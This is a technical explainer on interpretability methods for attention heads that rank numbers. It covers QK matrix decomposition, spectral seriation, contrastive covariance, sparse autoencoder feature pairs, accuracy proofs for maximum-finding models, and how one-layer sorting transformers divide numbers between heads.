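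The measure reached about 1.75 for the two-head baseline model, about 1.25 without layer normalisation, 0.8 without weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) and 0.35 without either. These values don't track performance. The model at 0.35 sorted with 100% accuracy, while the model at 1.25 got only about 90% right. The measure describes how tidy the tables are, and an untidy table can still rank the right key highest. The post also acknowledges that it treats the QK and OV circuits as independent, which they are not. The share of variation from step 6 is easier to compare across models because it has a fixed scale from 0 to 1.

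An average over the whole table gives pairs of tokens that the model hardly ever had to compare the same weight as all other pairs. Urdshals and Urdshals had this problem when they measured slopes. They divided the part of the table above the diagonal into regions, according to which of the two heads copies the numbers. In each region they took the difference between the first and last score of a row, divided it by the number of columns between them, and averaged over the rows. For a next-larger pattern, the scores should fall from left to right.

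The scores fell in all five regions that each made up more than 3% of the training data. The other four regions each made up less than 0.5%, because they lie far from the diagonal and matter only when neighbouring numbers in the sorted list are far apart. Among these four, the scores fell normally in one, were almost level in another, and rose in the other two, one of which had no training data. A wrong slope in such rare regions barely affects the model's performance, so it is better to weight each entry by how often its pair occurs in training, or at least to mark the rare pairs in the plot. The slope measure also misses any bump in the middle of a row, because it uses only the row's two ends.

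### Singular vectors and shuffled labels

It is tempting to look only at the key-side vectors in step 8, since the keys are what the head ranks. But a key-side vector that rises with the token value is not specific to an order signal. With $x$ and $y$ for the distances of key and query from the middle number, 3, the centred proximity table from above is

$$2xy - (x^2 - 2)$$

This is a sum of two rank-one patterns with strengths of 20 and 8.4. The key-side vector of the stronger one is $x$, a straight line through the token values, as in the order signal. The order signal's query-side vector is flat, because all queries give the same keys the highest scores. For the proximity signal, the query-side vector runs from negative to positive, so small queries give higher scores to small keys and large queries to large ones. The plot should therefore show both the query-side and key-side vectors.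 The maximum-finding models of Gross and colleagues are close to the flat case, since their scores hardly depend on the query.

When two patterns have nearly equal strength, the decomposition can return any mixture of them. This happens when a head places the numbers on a circle, where the sine and cosine patterns are equally strong. Each vector is a wave with an arbitrary starting point when plotted against token value, but plotting the two vectors against each other shows the circle.

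A small number of strong patterns is not evidence that a head works. In the sorting model without layer normalisation, the combined rank of the QK and OV tables dropped steeply around training step 100, and the heat maps looked less noisy than those of the finished model, but the model could not sort at that point.

Rank correlation, used in step 9, measures how closely two lists agree on the order of the same items, regardless of spacing. It is 1 for perfect agreement and −1 for exact reversal. Since the sign of a singular vector is arbitrary, only the absolute value matters here. To judge whether the correlation could be due to chance, one assigns the numbers to the tokens at random, recomputes it, and repeats this many times. Five tokens have 120 possible orders, two of which (ascending and descending) give a perfect result, so a perfect result occurs by chance 1.7% of the time. A search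 over a model's 144 heads would therefore turn up two or three perfect orderings of five tokens by chance. To account for this, each shuffle has to repeat the whole search, including the choice of head and singular vector. With 50 or more numbers, chance is no longer a serious explanation.

The shuffling test rules out only chance as an explanation. Small numbers are more common than large ones in ordinary text, so a head that scores tokens by their frequency would also pass.

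### When the order is unknown

Sometimes nobody knows the right order in advance, for example when the tokens are arbitrary symbols that a model has learned to rank, or words such as "rarely" and "often". If the head has an order signal, sorting the tokens by their entries in the strongest key-side vector recovers the order. The sorted list may be reversed, but the centred scores show which end the head gives higher scores.

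This becomes unreliable if the head attends only to near neighbours. Such a table has many patterns of similar strength, and a little noise mixes them. Spectral seriation is designed for this case. It needs only a similarity for every pair of tokens, for instance the average of the two centred scores that the pair has in the table. It then gives each token a coordinate $x$ so that similar tokens end up close together, by minimising

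$$\sum_{a<b} w_{ab}\,(x_a - x_b)^2$$

where $w_{ab}$ is the similarity of tokens $a$ and $b$. To stop all tokens from collapsing onto one point, the coordinates must average zero and have a fixed total length. Adding the same constant to every similarity doesn't change the solution, so negative values do no harm.

An ordering can be read from an eigenvector of the Laplacian, the matrix with each token's total similarity on its diagonal and the negative similarities everywhere else. The eigenvector with the smallest eigenvalue is constant, so it cannot order the tokens, and the one with the second-smallest eigenvalue is used instead. If the similarities fall steadily with distance in some hidden order, and there are no ties, sorting the tokens by their entries in this eigenvector provably recovers that order or its reverse.

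Suppose four symbols have these similarities:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | – | 0 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 0 | – | 1 |
| D | 2 | 2 | 1 | – |

Up to overall scale, the eigenvector's coordinates are 1 for C, 0.24 for A, −0.24 for D and −1 for B. The hidden order is therefore C, A, D, B, and every similarity falls with distance along it.

Seriation fails on a pure order signal. The averaged scores are then highest for the two largest tokens, however far apart they are, so the scores don't measure closeness. Trying both methods is worthwhile because the type of pattern is also unknown at the start. An order recovered this way still needs an interpretation, since the tokens could be sorted by size, frequency or word length.

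### Later layers: contrastive covariance

From the second layer on, the token embeddings are only part of the head's input. One simple workaround is to run the model on many texts, average the residual vectors at each number, and use these averages in place of the embeddings. All nine steps then apply, but averaging loses any information that depends on context.

In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) use the query and key vectors that a head computes on real inputs to look for the part of the query-key space where one chosen property produces a match.

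1. Choose a property, and collect many query vectors. For each one, find a key that matches the query in this property and a key that doesn't. The two keys should agree in everything else.
2. Multiply each query by its matching key as an outer product, $q^T k$. This is a square table with the products of every query entry and every key entry. Average the tables over all samples to get $C^+$.
3. Do the same with the non-matching keys to get $C^-$.
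4. Subtract: $\Delta C = C^+ - C^-$. Whatever the two sets of keys have in common cancels.
5. Take the singular value decomposition of $\Delta C$. The number of singular values needed to reach 99% of its squared size is the estimated rank of the property. The corresponding query-side and key-side vectors span the directions that carry it.
6. Swap the components of two keys along these directions and check whether the attention moves with them.

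A property with the values +1 and −1 shows why the subtraction works. The product of the query value and the key value is 1 for matching pairs and −1 for the others, so the difference is 2. For any unrelated property, the average product is the same in both sets, so the difference is 0.

Lee and colleagues first tested the method on a task where they knew the answer. They trained single heads to find which of 16 vectors matched a query vector in two hidden variables and report the label stored in it. The heads had dimension 8 or 16, and the hidden variables had between 2 and 12 dimensions each. As long as the head had enough dimensions for both variables together, the method recovered their ranks. When a variable consisted of three signs, its eight possible values appeared as the corners of a cube in the recovered directions. Swapping the components for both variables moved all the attention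 from the original vector to the new target, while swapping the same number of random directions had a much smaller effect.

When the variables needed more dimensions than the head had, the head stored them in overlapping directions (superposition), and the method no longer found the right ranks. The swap test is also less informative near this limit, because swapping almost all of a key's dimensions shifts the attention no matter which directions you pick.

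They then applied the method to two language models, Llama 3.1-8B Instruct and Qwen 3-4B Instruct. Some heads pick out the members of a category from a list, such as all the fruits. In Llama, each of five categories gave a $\Delta C$ of rank one. This may partly reflect the experimental design, because the queries in each contrast are all for the same category and so are similar. Swapping components in the resulting five dimensions moved much, but not all, of the attention from one category to another.

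The other test comes closer to testing order. The prompts listed nine objects in nine boxes and then asked which box held a certain object. A head can find the box by the object's identity or by its place in the list, for example "second". Identity took up 9 or 10 dimensions, while place in the list took up only 2 or 3. Swapping both sets of components moved most of the attention to the new box.

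However, being second in the list doesn't give an object a smaller numerical value than the object in third place. Lee and colleagues show that the places form separate clusters, with queries and keys aligned. This separation alone doesn't show whether neighbouring places lie closer together, as a proximity signal would require.

The method could test for numerical order by, for example, pairing a query of 50 with 60 as the matching key and 40 as the non-matching key. Both keys are equally far from 50, so a symmetrical proximity signal cancels. A proximity test would contrast the keys 49 and 51 with 40 and 60, so that a steady preference for larger keys cancels. The sum of the diagonal entries of $\Delta C$ is the average score of the matching keys minus that of the non-matching keys, before division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$. In the order test, a positive sum means that larger keys score higher.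 The queries have to vary, because a single fixed query vector gives $\Delta C$ rank one whatever the head does.

Lee and colleagues apply their method to categories and to objects in boxes, not to the size of numbers, but they cite a study that found a numerical comparison using a different method. In that study, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a quantity from a model's internal vectors, for line width and character count, and found that the two interact in the query-key space.

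Since a score is linear in the query, the recovered directions also split each score into a part from place in the list, a part from identity, and an unexplained remainder. In a worked example, Lee and colleagues found a head that relied more on identity than on place and gave some of its score to the wrong box. If the two sets of directions overlap, the shared part counts towards whichever set you remove first. The remainder is a useful check, and it would also show how much of a head's score a supposed order signal accounts for.

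### Later layers: pairs of features

Contrastive covariance requires a guess about what to look for. Sparse autoencoders avoid the guess. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite each residual vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. The directions are its features, and many of them respond to something recognisable, such as a word or a topic. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and activation $a_i$, the score becomes a double sum, apart from a reconstruction error:

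$$s = \frac{1}{\sqrt{d_{head}}} \sum_{i,j} a_i(\text{query})\; a_j(\text{key})\; \big(d_i W_Q W_K^T d_j^T\big)$$

The bracket depends only on the weights and is a QK matrix with features in place of tokens. If the entry for two features is 0.5 after the division and their activations are 2 and 3, the pair adds 3 to the score.

For numbers, how one reads the order depends on which features the dictionary contains. If it had separate features for small, medium and large numbers, one could arrange them by size and look for a ranking or a diagonal band. If it had a single feature that became more active as the number grew, that feature's activation would encode the order, and a single positive entry in its column would be enough for an order signal. The feature table would then show no ranking, and one would have to plot activation against number.

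Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compute the two halves of such a table without running the model on any text. Multiplying a feature's direction by the next layer's query weights shows how the feature changes which positions its own position attends to, and multiplying it by the key weights shows how the feature changes which positions attend to its own. Across the models they studied, features contributed most strongly to attention in the middle layers. The scale factor from step 2 is only approximate here, because the calculation has to apply layer normalisation to each feature separately, whereas the model normalises the whole vector.

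Friedman, Bhaskar and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting Rule-Based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers*, turn feature pairs into readable rules for GPT-2 small. They trained an autoencoder on the output of every head and asked which pairs of input features switch each output feature on. A skip-gram rule has the form "if this token came earlier and that token is here now, the feature is on". For example, one feature in the first layer responds to "then" after an earlier "If". The number of possible pairs is enormous, so for each output feature they kept the 100 input features that promote it most when attended to, and the 100 best-matching query features for each of those. They ranked these 10,000 pairs and used the best as rules to predict whether the output feature would be active. About 100 rules were enough to describe most features well, although the rules worked less well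 in later layers.

The paper also describes absence rules, in which another token draws attention away and switches the feature off. For example, one feature responds to the end of a web address unless "twitter" appears in it. Inserting such distracting tokens into test sentences lowered the activations. It is less clear how common these rules are, because the paper's figures range from over a quarter of features to a majority of those with skip-gram rules. A few examples showed counting rules, which depend on how often a token occurs.

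An order signal would appear as absence rules. In a head that finds the maximum, for example, 8 promotes the output "8" unless 20 is also in the list. A full description would need such a rule for every pair of numbers, or 2,016 rules for 64 numbers, while the single formula $s = k$ contains all of them. A list of the strongest rules would probably look like unrelated exceptions. So for numerical order, the scores behind the rules are more useful than the rules. Friedman and colleagues don't examine numerical order. They also point out that their rules assume one decisive feature at each position, while the real score can depend on many pairs at once.

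Ordinary models are hard to read in practice because so many components are involved. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, continued training GPT-2 with a penalty on every attention link between two positions. This left only 0.22% of the links active and raised the model's loss from 3.48 to about 3.50. They then traced how features influence each other in ten example prompts. To account for 90% of an influence, the sparse model needed on average 16.1 times fewer pairs of positions within heads than the original. One of the tasks was to name a number larger than one mentioned earlier, but the comparison measured circuit size and did not test whether the scores of the heads involved rise with the number. Reading those scores would be a natural next step, but the result would describe the retrained model, and the original GPT-2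 might do the task differently.

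## How do models store a single ranking of all tokens?

To find the largest number in a list, an attention head needs only an order signal. The largest number is the same for every query token, so a single ranking of the keys is enough. The maximum-finding models of Gross and colleagues contain the cleanest known example of such a ranking.

### A ranking learned for finding the maximum

These models output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. They have a single attention head, no biases and no layer normalisation, and the embeddings and the head both have dimension 32. The answer comes from the last position, so the fourth number is always the query, and all four numbers are keys.

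Gross and colleagues trained each of 151 models on 384,000 random lists, less than 2.5% of the 16.8 million possible ones. On average, the models gave the right answer on 99.92% of all possible lists, so they can't simply have memorised the answers.

The singular value decomposition of the QK matrix shows that the ranking is stored in one dominant pattern. Before division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, this pattern has a singular value of about 7,800 and the next has one of about 13, so the matrix is almost rank one. The dominant pattern's query-side vector is nearly constant, with all 64 entries close to 0.124 (a perfectly flat vector of length one would have 0.125 everywhere). Its key-side vector rises steadily with the number. Together they produce the slope of about 1.24 per unit, which adds up to about 78 from key 0 to key 63.

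The large first singular value comes almost entirely from the ranking, not from row constants, which softmax ignores. If the key-side vector were a straight line with a mean of zero, a strength of 7,800 would produce a slope of 1.16 per unit. A row constant would use up part of that strength and make the slope smaller, but the measured slope is slightly larger.

The number's place in the list hardly matters. The part of the score that depends on place has an average size of 0.31, a quarter of the effect of one step in value, and setting it to zero left the accuracy unchanged.

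### One list, step by step

Suppose the list is 12, 47, 45, 30, so that the query is 30. With a slope of 1.236 per unit, the scores relative to the largest number are:

| Key | Score relative to 47 | Share of attention |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −43.3 | almost 0 |
| 47 | 0 | 92.2% |
| 45 | −2.5 | 7.8% |
| 30 | −21.0 | almost 0 |

The OV circuit then copies what the head attends to. In the trained models, the diagonal entries of the OV table are on average 21.7 higher than the other entries. If every row matched this average, the output "47" would gain 0.922 × 21.7, or about 20, and "45" would gain about 1.7, so the model would answer 47. If 12 came last instead, it would be the query, but the attention shares would stay the same.

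Real OV tables are less even, so errors are more likely on lists where the second-largest token is close to the maximum. In the model that Gross and colleagues examined most closely, full attention to the maximum typically puts the right answer at least 7 ahead of any other. In the worst case, full attention to some other token could favour a wrong answer by about 43. A token one below the maximum gets about a third as much attention as the maximum, so it can favour a wrong answer by about 13, which is more than the 7-point lead. This figure falls to 1.1 for a token three below the maximum and 0.3 for a token four below. These worst cases rarely occur together, or the models would make many more mistakes.

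Copying is also less reliable for numbers below about 7, where the diagonal entry is not always the largest in its row. This affects the answer only when all four numbers are that small, which happens in about 0.01% of lists.

### What the accuracy proofs add

Gross and colleagues used their explanation of the model to prove lower bounds on its accuracy, whereas most interpretability studies support an explanation with plots and ablations. Each proof computes a number from the weights that cannot exceed the model's true accuracy over all possible lists. The proof sets whatever the explanation leaves out to the values that would lower accuracy the most, while an ordinary ablation would set it to zero or an average.

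The simplest proof is to run the model on all 16.8 million lists. This gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding of the model, but it takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations.

The cubic proof, named for how its number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size, needs only about 34 million operations. It splits the model into the QK circuit, the OV circuit and the direct path from the query's embedding to the output. For a model of this kind, it is enough to check lists with at most three different numbers: the maximum, the query and one other. The model gets a more varied list right if it gets right every such simpler list made from the same numbers, with the same maximum and query. The proof also assumes the least favourable order of the numbers.

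The sub-cubic proofs take 2 to 4 million operations and are the first to rely on the ranking. Since the head gives little attention to numbers well below the maximum, these proofs assume that all such numbers have the most harmful OV entries found among them, rather than checking each number separately. One version also replaces the QK matrix with a low-rank approximation and bounds the error.

| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy | Values left unexplained |
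|---|---|---|
| Brute force | 99.92% | about 1 billion |
| Cubic | 95.3% | about 16,000 |
| Sub-cubic | 70.2% | about 8,000 |
| Sub-cubic with low-rank QK | 67.5% | about 4,000 |

The last column is a rough count of the numbers each proof has to take from the model without explaining them.

The models are right on 99.92% of lists, but the proof guarantees only 67.5%. The gap comes from the proof's worst-case assumptions about everything it doesn't describe. The 67.5% therefore doesn't measure how often the models succeed or how much of their behaviour the ranking accounts for.

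Most of the loss comes at the step from 95.3% to 70.2%, before the low-rank approximation of the QK matrix. Part of this loss occurs because the sub-cubic proofs do not cover lists whose runner-up is too close to the maximum, about 6.9% of lists in the closely examined model. The proofs also treat the parts of the model separately, so they combine worst cases that may never occur on the same list. Approximating the QK matrix loses only another 2.7 points. The single ranking therefore describes the scores well, and the larger gaps are in the account of how the scores and the OV circuit work together. Gross and colleagues acknowledge that they could not shorten the OV part of the proof much.

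The models also differ in how close their QK matrices are to rank one. Proofs that use a rank-one approximation tend to give better guarantees for models with a larger ratio of the first singular value to the second. In the type of proof where this trend is clearest, the ratio accounts for about 41% of the variation in the guarantees.

Small errors in the ranking are hard to limit tightly without multiplying full matrices. The QK matrix is a product of four matrices (the query weights, the key weights and an embedding matrix on each side). After Gross and colleagues removed the strongest patterns from each of these, the remainder could change the score difference between two keys by at most about 0.35 on average across the models, far less than the 1.24 between neighbouring numbers. Calculating the 0.35 limit requires multiplying the four remainders together. When they multiplied only the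 largest singular values of the remainders, the limit rose to about 8.3, nearly seven steps of the ranking. A proof that avoids the full multiplication entirely guarantees only 31.6% accuracy.

The remainder is probably not entirely random, though it looks like noise. When Gross and colleagues replaced its entries with random values, a row's largest error was about four standard deviations smaller than in the real model. The real errors are larger for large queries and keys. The researchers suggest this is because the runner-up is usually further below the maximum when the maximum is large, so a little noise does less damage.

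*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) later applied such proofs to networks that learned to combine the elements of mathematical groups. The proofs worked for a large share of the networks, and many of the networks where they failed did not fit the proposed explanation. A failed proof can therefore mean that the explanation is wrong, not just incomplete. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) says the main obstacle to using these proofs on larger models is that they have to be written by hand.

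### Longer lists

The same approach works on longer lists if the models train on them. Gross and colleagues trained another 604 models, including some for lists of 5, 10 and 20 numbers. The models' estimated accuracy stayed at 99.5% or above, and the cubic proof guaranteed 94.1%, 91.4% and 88.4% for the three lengths, respectively. For lists of 20, the proof took less than two minutes. Running a model on every such list would take about $2^{70}$ times the computation used to train GPT-3.

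A ranking learned on short lists is less reliable on long ones. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) reports that a softmax model's accuracy at finding the maximum fell from 99.2% to 24.1% as the sets grew. The items in this task have continuous priorities instead of number tokens, so two priorities can be almost equal.

Spread-out attention is one cause, but apparently not the only one. *Attention at Absolute Zero* (2026) describes a softmax network that was right on 17.6% of sets with 4,096 items. Counting only the highest score, which eliminates the spreading, raised this to 36.3%. The paper attributes the remaining errors to learned offsets that sharper attention doesn't remove. A layer that compares the priorities directly and then counts only the top one was right on at least 99.95% of sets with up to 16,384 items.

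### Agents that sort by swapping neighbours

A rougher ranking can develop in models that never have to output the largest number. Bhalla, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model*, trained 475 small transformers to sort the numbers 1 to 6 or 1 to 8 by swapping neighbours. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model, called an agent, learns from rewards instead of correct answers. The reward is 1 for a swap that completes the sorting and -0.001 for any other swap. Each agent has one attention head per layer and an embedding dimension between 2 and 128.

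Bhalla and colleagues used the scores that the last position gives to all the numbers, because only that position can attend to the whole list. They then calculated the proportion of non-inversions, which is the share of pairs in the list where the larger number also has the higher score. For example, if the list 3, 1, 2 has scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, the order is right for 3 and 1 and for 3 and 2, but wrong for 1 and 2, so the proportion is two thirds. Random scores would give 50%.

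For lists of six, the average proportion of correctly ordered pairs rose with the embedding dimension and levelled off at 87%, or about 2 wrong pairs out of 15. For lists of eight, it levelled off at 78% among the agents that sorted accurately, or about 6 wrong pairs out of 28. (The plot's caption gives more than 80% for both lengths.) Agents that never learned to sort lists of eight well reached only 57%. Even the better averages are well below the nearly perfect ranking in the maximum-finding models.

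The agents' swaps also fit a ranking. Bhalla and colleagues propose that an agent compares the scores of neighbouring numbers and swaps the pair with the largest drop from left to right. If each score equals the number itself, the largest drop in the list 2, 5, 1, 6, 3, 4 is from 5 to 1, so the agent swaps them. With a perfect ranking, a drop always means that the pair is in the wrong order, so this rule never makes a bad swap.

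Among accurate agents, the rule predicted 76.2% of the swaps for lists of six and 76.8% for lists of eight. The actual swap was among the rule's top two choices in 94.0% and 92.5% of cases. Picking a possible swap at random would match the first choice only 20% and 14% of the time, so the rule is clearly related to what the agents do, though it misses about a quarter of the swaps. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that either measure could stand in for the other, but the two share only 56% of their variation, so each would be a rough substitute.

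Accuracy levels off at a much smaller embedding dimension than the order signal does. For lists of six, the agents trained longest came close to perfect accuracy at an embedding dimension of about 6, while the non-inversion measure kept rising until about 30. An agent can therefore sort well with a weak ranking in its scores, so its accuracy doesn't measure the quality of that ranking.

A rank-one score needs only one dimension, so it is unclear why a better ranking needs so many. The extra dimensions may help keep a number's value separate from its place in the list. Or smaller agents may rely on some other rule that these measures don't detect. Bhalla and colleagues interpret the rise as a sign that larger agents form a better internal model of the task, but their experiments don't rule out these other explanations.

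The study also provides weaker evidence about the weights than the maximum-finding models do. Bhalla and colleagues measured scores on actual lists, so the scores include the effect of the learned position embeddings. The same number can get different scores in different positions, and in one accurate agent they plotted, each number's scores varied widely. They argue that ordered scores imply an ordered direction in the embeddings. That seems plausible for the average scores, but checking it would require computing the table from the token embeddings alone. They also did not test whether changing the scores changes which swaps the agents choose.

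### Why a ranking can't express closeness to the query

With a single ranking, the relative attention among keys is the same for every query, because softmax cancels anything the query adds to its whole row. In the maximum-finding models, key 20 scores about 14.8 higher than key 8 whether the query is 7 or 21, so the head favours key 20 both when it is the more distant key (query 7) and when it is the nearer one (query 21).

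The scores contain distances between keys. The scores of keys 7 and 8 differ by about 1.2, and those of keys 8 and 20 by about 14.8. The swapping rule uses these differences between two numbers that the last position can attend to. The attention scores can't favour the keys nearest the query, but a later part of a model could compare an attended number with the query, whose embedding is still in the residual stream.

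The small remainder of the QK matrix in the maximum-finding models varies with the query. The matrix's second singular value is about 13, so no entry of this remainder can exceed about 2.3 after division by $\sqrt{d_{head}}$, compared with a range of 78 for the ranking. Any proximity signal in the remainder would be far too weak to make 8 score higher than 20 for the query 7.

The non-inversion measure helps distinguish order from proximity in the swap-sorting agents. If their scores depended only on closeness to the last number, a large last number would put the keys in the right order and a small one would reverse them, so the measure would average about 50% over all lists. Bhalla and colleagues found higher values, which point to an order signal, although a proximity signal could be mixed in.

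## How does a one-layer sorting model find the next larger number?

To sort a list, a model has to compare the remaining numbers with the one it wrote last, and a single ranking of all tokens can't make that comparison. Several small studies since 2023 have trained one-layer transformers to sort, and most found the next-larger pattern in the query-key circuit.

These models read an unsorted list followed by a separator token, SEP, and then write the numbers in ascending order. For the list 7, 5, 12, 3, the full training sequence is

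[7, 5, 12, 3, SEP, 3, 5, 7, 12]

At SEP and at each sorted number except the last, the model has to predict the token that follows. The other predictions don't count towards the loss.

| Current token | Larger numbers in the context | Attends mostly to | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEP | (no comparison) | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 5, 7, 12 | 5 | 5 |
| 5 | 7, 12 | 7 | 7 |
| 7 | 12 | 12 | 12 |

SEP has no numerical value, so its row of the QK matrix only needs an order signal that gives smaller numbers higher scores. From the first 3 onwards, the query is a number, and the head attends to the smallest number larger than the query. In every row, the OV circuit then copies the attended number to the output.

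The head doesn't have to track which numbers the model has already written. At the sorted 5, the context contains 3 twice and 5 twice, but none of these four tokens is larger than 5. The model hasn't yet written any of the larger numbers, so comparing each number with 5 is enough to exclude those already written.

A model without attention could use only the current token, so its best strategy would be to always predict the current number plus one. For lists of ten different numbers between 0 and 50, that prediction is right 10 times out of 51, or about 20%.

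### The band above the diagonal

In a heat map of the QK matrix, with queries down the side and keys along the top, the next-larger pattern appears as a bright band just above the diagonal. In the row for 10, the scores are low up to and including key 10, jump at 11, and then fall as the keys get larger. The diagonal has to be dark because the current number is always in the context, and copying it would repeat it in the output.

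How far the band has to reach depends on the gaps in the training lists. If a list contains $\ell$ different numbers out of $N$ possible ones, the average gap between neighbours in the sorted list is

$$\bar{\delta} = \frac{N+1}{\ell+1}$$

For ten numbers between 0 and 50, the average gap is 52/11, or about 4.7. Around 9% of the gaps are larger than 10 and only 0.35% are larger than 20, so a list with one very large gap is a good place to look for errors.

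### The same pattern in three projects

In January 2023, Bagiński and Kolly described the pattern in a hackathon report, *One Attention Head Is All You Need for Sorting Fixed-Length Lists*. Their model had a single attention layer and no MLPs (the layers that process each position separately in an ordinary transformer). It attended to tokens in the unsorted list that were greater than the current one, with more weight on those closer in value. The pattern was clearest in models with one head, and models with more heads learned more complex algorithms.

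McDougall set a two-head version as a public puzzle in October 2023 and published a solution the following month. The solution confirmed the basic rule and also found that the less important head handles numbers from about 28 to 37, while the other head handles most of the rest. The model can fail on lists with large gaps, as the rarity of such gaps would suggest.

The third refinement applies when three numbers $x < y < z$ are close together. The query $x$ often attends more to $z$ than to $y$, but the model still correctly predicts $y$ because of how the OV circuit affects the output scores. Attending to a number raises that number's score most, but it also slightly raises the scores of the numbers just below it and lowers the scores of those just above it.

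Suppose that $x$ gives 45% of its attention to $y$ and 55% to $z$. Attending fully to either number would raise its own output score by 10. Attending to $y$ would also lower $z$ by 3, and attending to $z$ would also raise $y$ by 6. These values are made up, but they show how the correction works:

$$\text{score}(y) = 0.45 \times 10 + 0.55 \times 6 = 7.8$$
$$\text{score}(z) = 0.55 \times 10 - 0.45 \times 3 = 4.15$$

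The model correctly predicts $y$, although someone reading only the QK matrix would expect an error. The matrix shows the general rule, but it isn't always enough to predict the model's output.

Gatmiry and colleagues report something similar in two-layer sorters that don't use their second attention layer. These models still predict the right number when they attend most to the wrong token. Gatmiry and colleagues suspect that attention picks out a few candidates and that the MLPs and the unembedding select one of them. McDougall's model has no MLPs, so its OV circuit has to select one.

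### How two heads come to share the numbers

Urdshals and Urdshals used McDougall's set-up to study how the pattern develops during training. Their baseline model sorts lists of ten different numbers from 0 to 50. It has embeddings of dimension 96, two heads of dimension 48, layer normalisation and weight decay. They trained it on 150,000 lists, but there are about 12.8 billion ways to choose ten of the 51 numbers, so the model can't have memorised the answers. Its loss was the same on lists it had not seen.

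They tracked two measures of complexity alongside the loss. Circuit rank is the sum of the ranks of all the QK and OV tables. For two heads, it starts at 4 × 48 = 192. The local learning coefficient estimates the breadth of the region of good parameter values around the current model, and a broader region counts as a simpler model.

The baseline model went through three stages:

1. In the first hundred or so steps the loss fell steeply, and a diagonal began to form in the OV tables.
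2. Both heads then copied numbers from overlapping ranges. Loss, circuit rank and learning coefficient stayed roughly level.
3. The heads split the vocabulary into separate ranges, each copied by one head. Circuit rank and the learning coefficient fell, and the loss improved a little further.

The QK tables changed along with the OV tables. In the third stage, they broke up into patches that reflect the ranges the heads copy. A head's QK table is therefore hard to interpret without its OV table. If a head doesn't copy 30, its scores for key 30 can be in any order without much effect on the output, as long as they don't draw attention away from numbers the head does copy.

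Sorting doesn't require the split. *Measuring Structure Development in Algorithmic Transformers* reports that a model with one head reached 100% accuracy after about 100 steps. Its QK and OV tables showed the expected patterns, and stripes parallel to the diagonal later appeared in the OV table. These stripes would appear if attending to a number raised or lowered the logits of nearby numbers by fixed amounts, as in McDougall's analysis.

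Sorting does not require the circuit rank to fall either. When Urdshals and Urdshals trained the two-head model without weight decay, the rank never fell, but the model still developed the band above the diagonal by step 133 and reached the lowest loss of all their models. It also still split the vocabulary, though less cleanly. The fall in rank therefore seems to come from weight decay, which shrinks directions that the model hardly uses. Urdshals and Urdshals found that the learning coefficient fell in both runs, which they take as evidence that the split is a simpler solution than overlapping heads.

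### Why the ranges are the size they are

Urdshals and Urdshals explain the size of the ranges by the gaps between numbers in the training lists. Suppose the current number is 10 and the list also contains 12 and 15. If the scores fall by the same amount with each column, 12 scores higher than 15 by three times that amount. Lists with smaller gaps therefore need a steeper slope to produce the same difference in score. For a given overall size of the scores, a row can fall more steeply over a short range than over a long one, so small gaps should lead to small ranges.

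The trained models fit this account well. Models trained on lists of 20 numbers, with a mean gap of 2.5, formed more and smaller ranges, while models trained on a vocabulary from 0 to 200, with a mean gap of 18.3, formed larger ones. Urdshals and Urdshals multiplied each model's slope, measured relative to the overall size of its weights, by the mean gap. Their fitted line puts the product at about 0.48 for a gap of 2.5 and 0.54 for a gap of 18.3, so the typical lead of the right number over the next one hardly changes even though the gap grows sevenfold.

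This is still a correlation. They acknowledge that they did not change the slopes of a trained model to test whether it then sorted lists with different gaps best. The account also treats all gaps in a dataset as equal to the mean and all rows as straight lines. In the model with the larger vocabulary, the square patches that appeared late in training didn't always match the ranges in the OV tables, and one head ended up copying the whole vocabulary.

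An ablation can test directly whether heads divide a vocabulary among themselves. *Bau Lab May Mech Interp Puzzle*, a blog post, does this for a small transformer that counts the different symbols in a sequence of ten. Each of the four heads in its second layer handles its own group of symbols. Replacing a head's output with its average reduced accuracy to 0% on inputs that contained symbols from its group and left it at 100% on other inputs. The same test would work on a sorting model.

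### Closer numbers and copy suppression

With smaller gaps in the training data, the second head can take on a different role. Urdshals and Urdshals repeatedly removed lists with large gaps from the training set until the mean gap fell from 4.7 to 2.2. At first the model split the vocabulary as before, but into more ranges. Then the ranges of one head shrank until they disappeared. That head developed a negative OV diagonal across all the numbers, while the other head copied all of them.

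This is copy suppression, in which a head lowers the output score of the tokens it attends to. Earlier work had found it in GPT-2. The QK tables of the two heads had become similar, so both heads attend to the next larger number, but one raises that number's output score and the other lowers it. A perfect band above the diagonal of a head's QK table therefore doesn't show that the head promotes the right answer.

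The suppressing head contributes little. When Urdshals and Urdshals replaced its output with its average over the dataset, accuracy didn't change and the loss rose slightly. Predictions also became less certain, so the head normally makes the model a little more confident. In GPT-2, by contrast, copy suppression seems to reduce overconfidence. Urdshals and Urdshals suggest that the suppressing head adjusts confidence in whichever direction lowers the loss. Their model is right almost every time, so more confidence lowers its loss.

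How subtraction raises confidence is less clear. If both heads had identical attention patterns and the suppressing head subtracted what it attended to, it would reduce the right answer's lead. So the suppressing head must either attend relatively more to the wrong candidates or lower their scores through off-diagonal entries in its OV table. The comparison with GPT-2 is also loose, because GPT-2's suppressing heads are in a later layer and can react to what earlier heads have copied, while both heads in the sorting model work in parallel.

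The change from 4.7 to 2.2 altered more than the mean gap. The variance of the gaps also fell, from 14.7 to 2.2. To separate the two, Urdshals and Urdshals built lists from restricted sets of gaps, keeping the mean near 5:

| Allowed gaps | Mean gap | Variance | What the two heads do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 9 | 5.0 | 4.9 | one head sorts, the other is almost switched off |
| 2 to 12 | 5.1 | 7.6 | one copies, the other suppresses |
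| 2 to 21 | 5.2 | 10.8 | the heads split the vocabulary |

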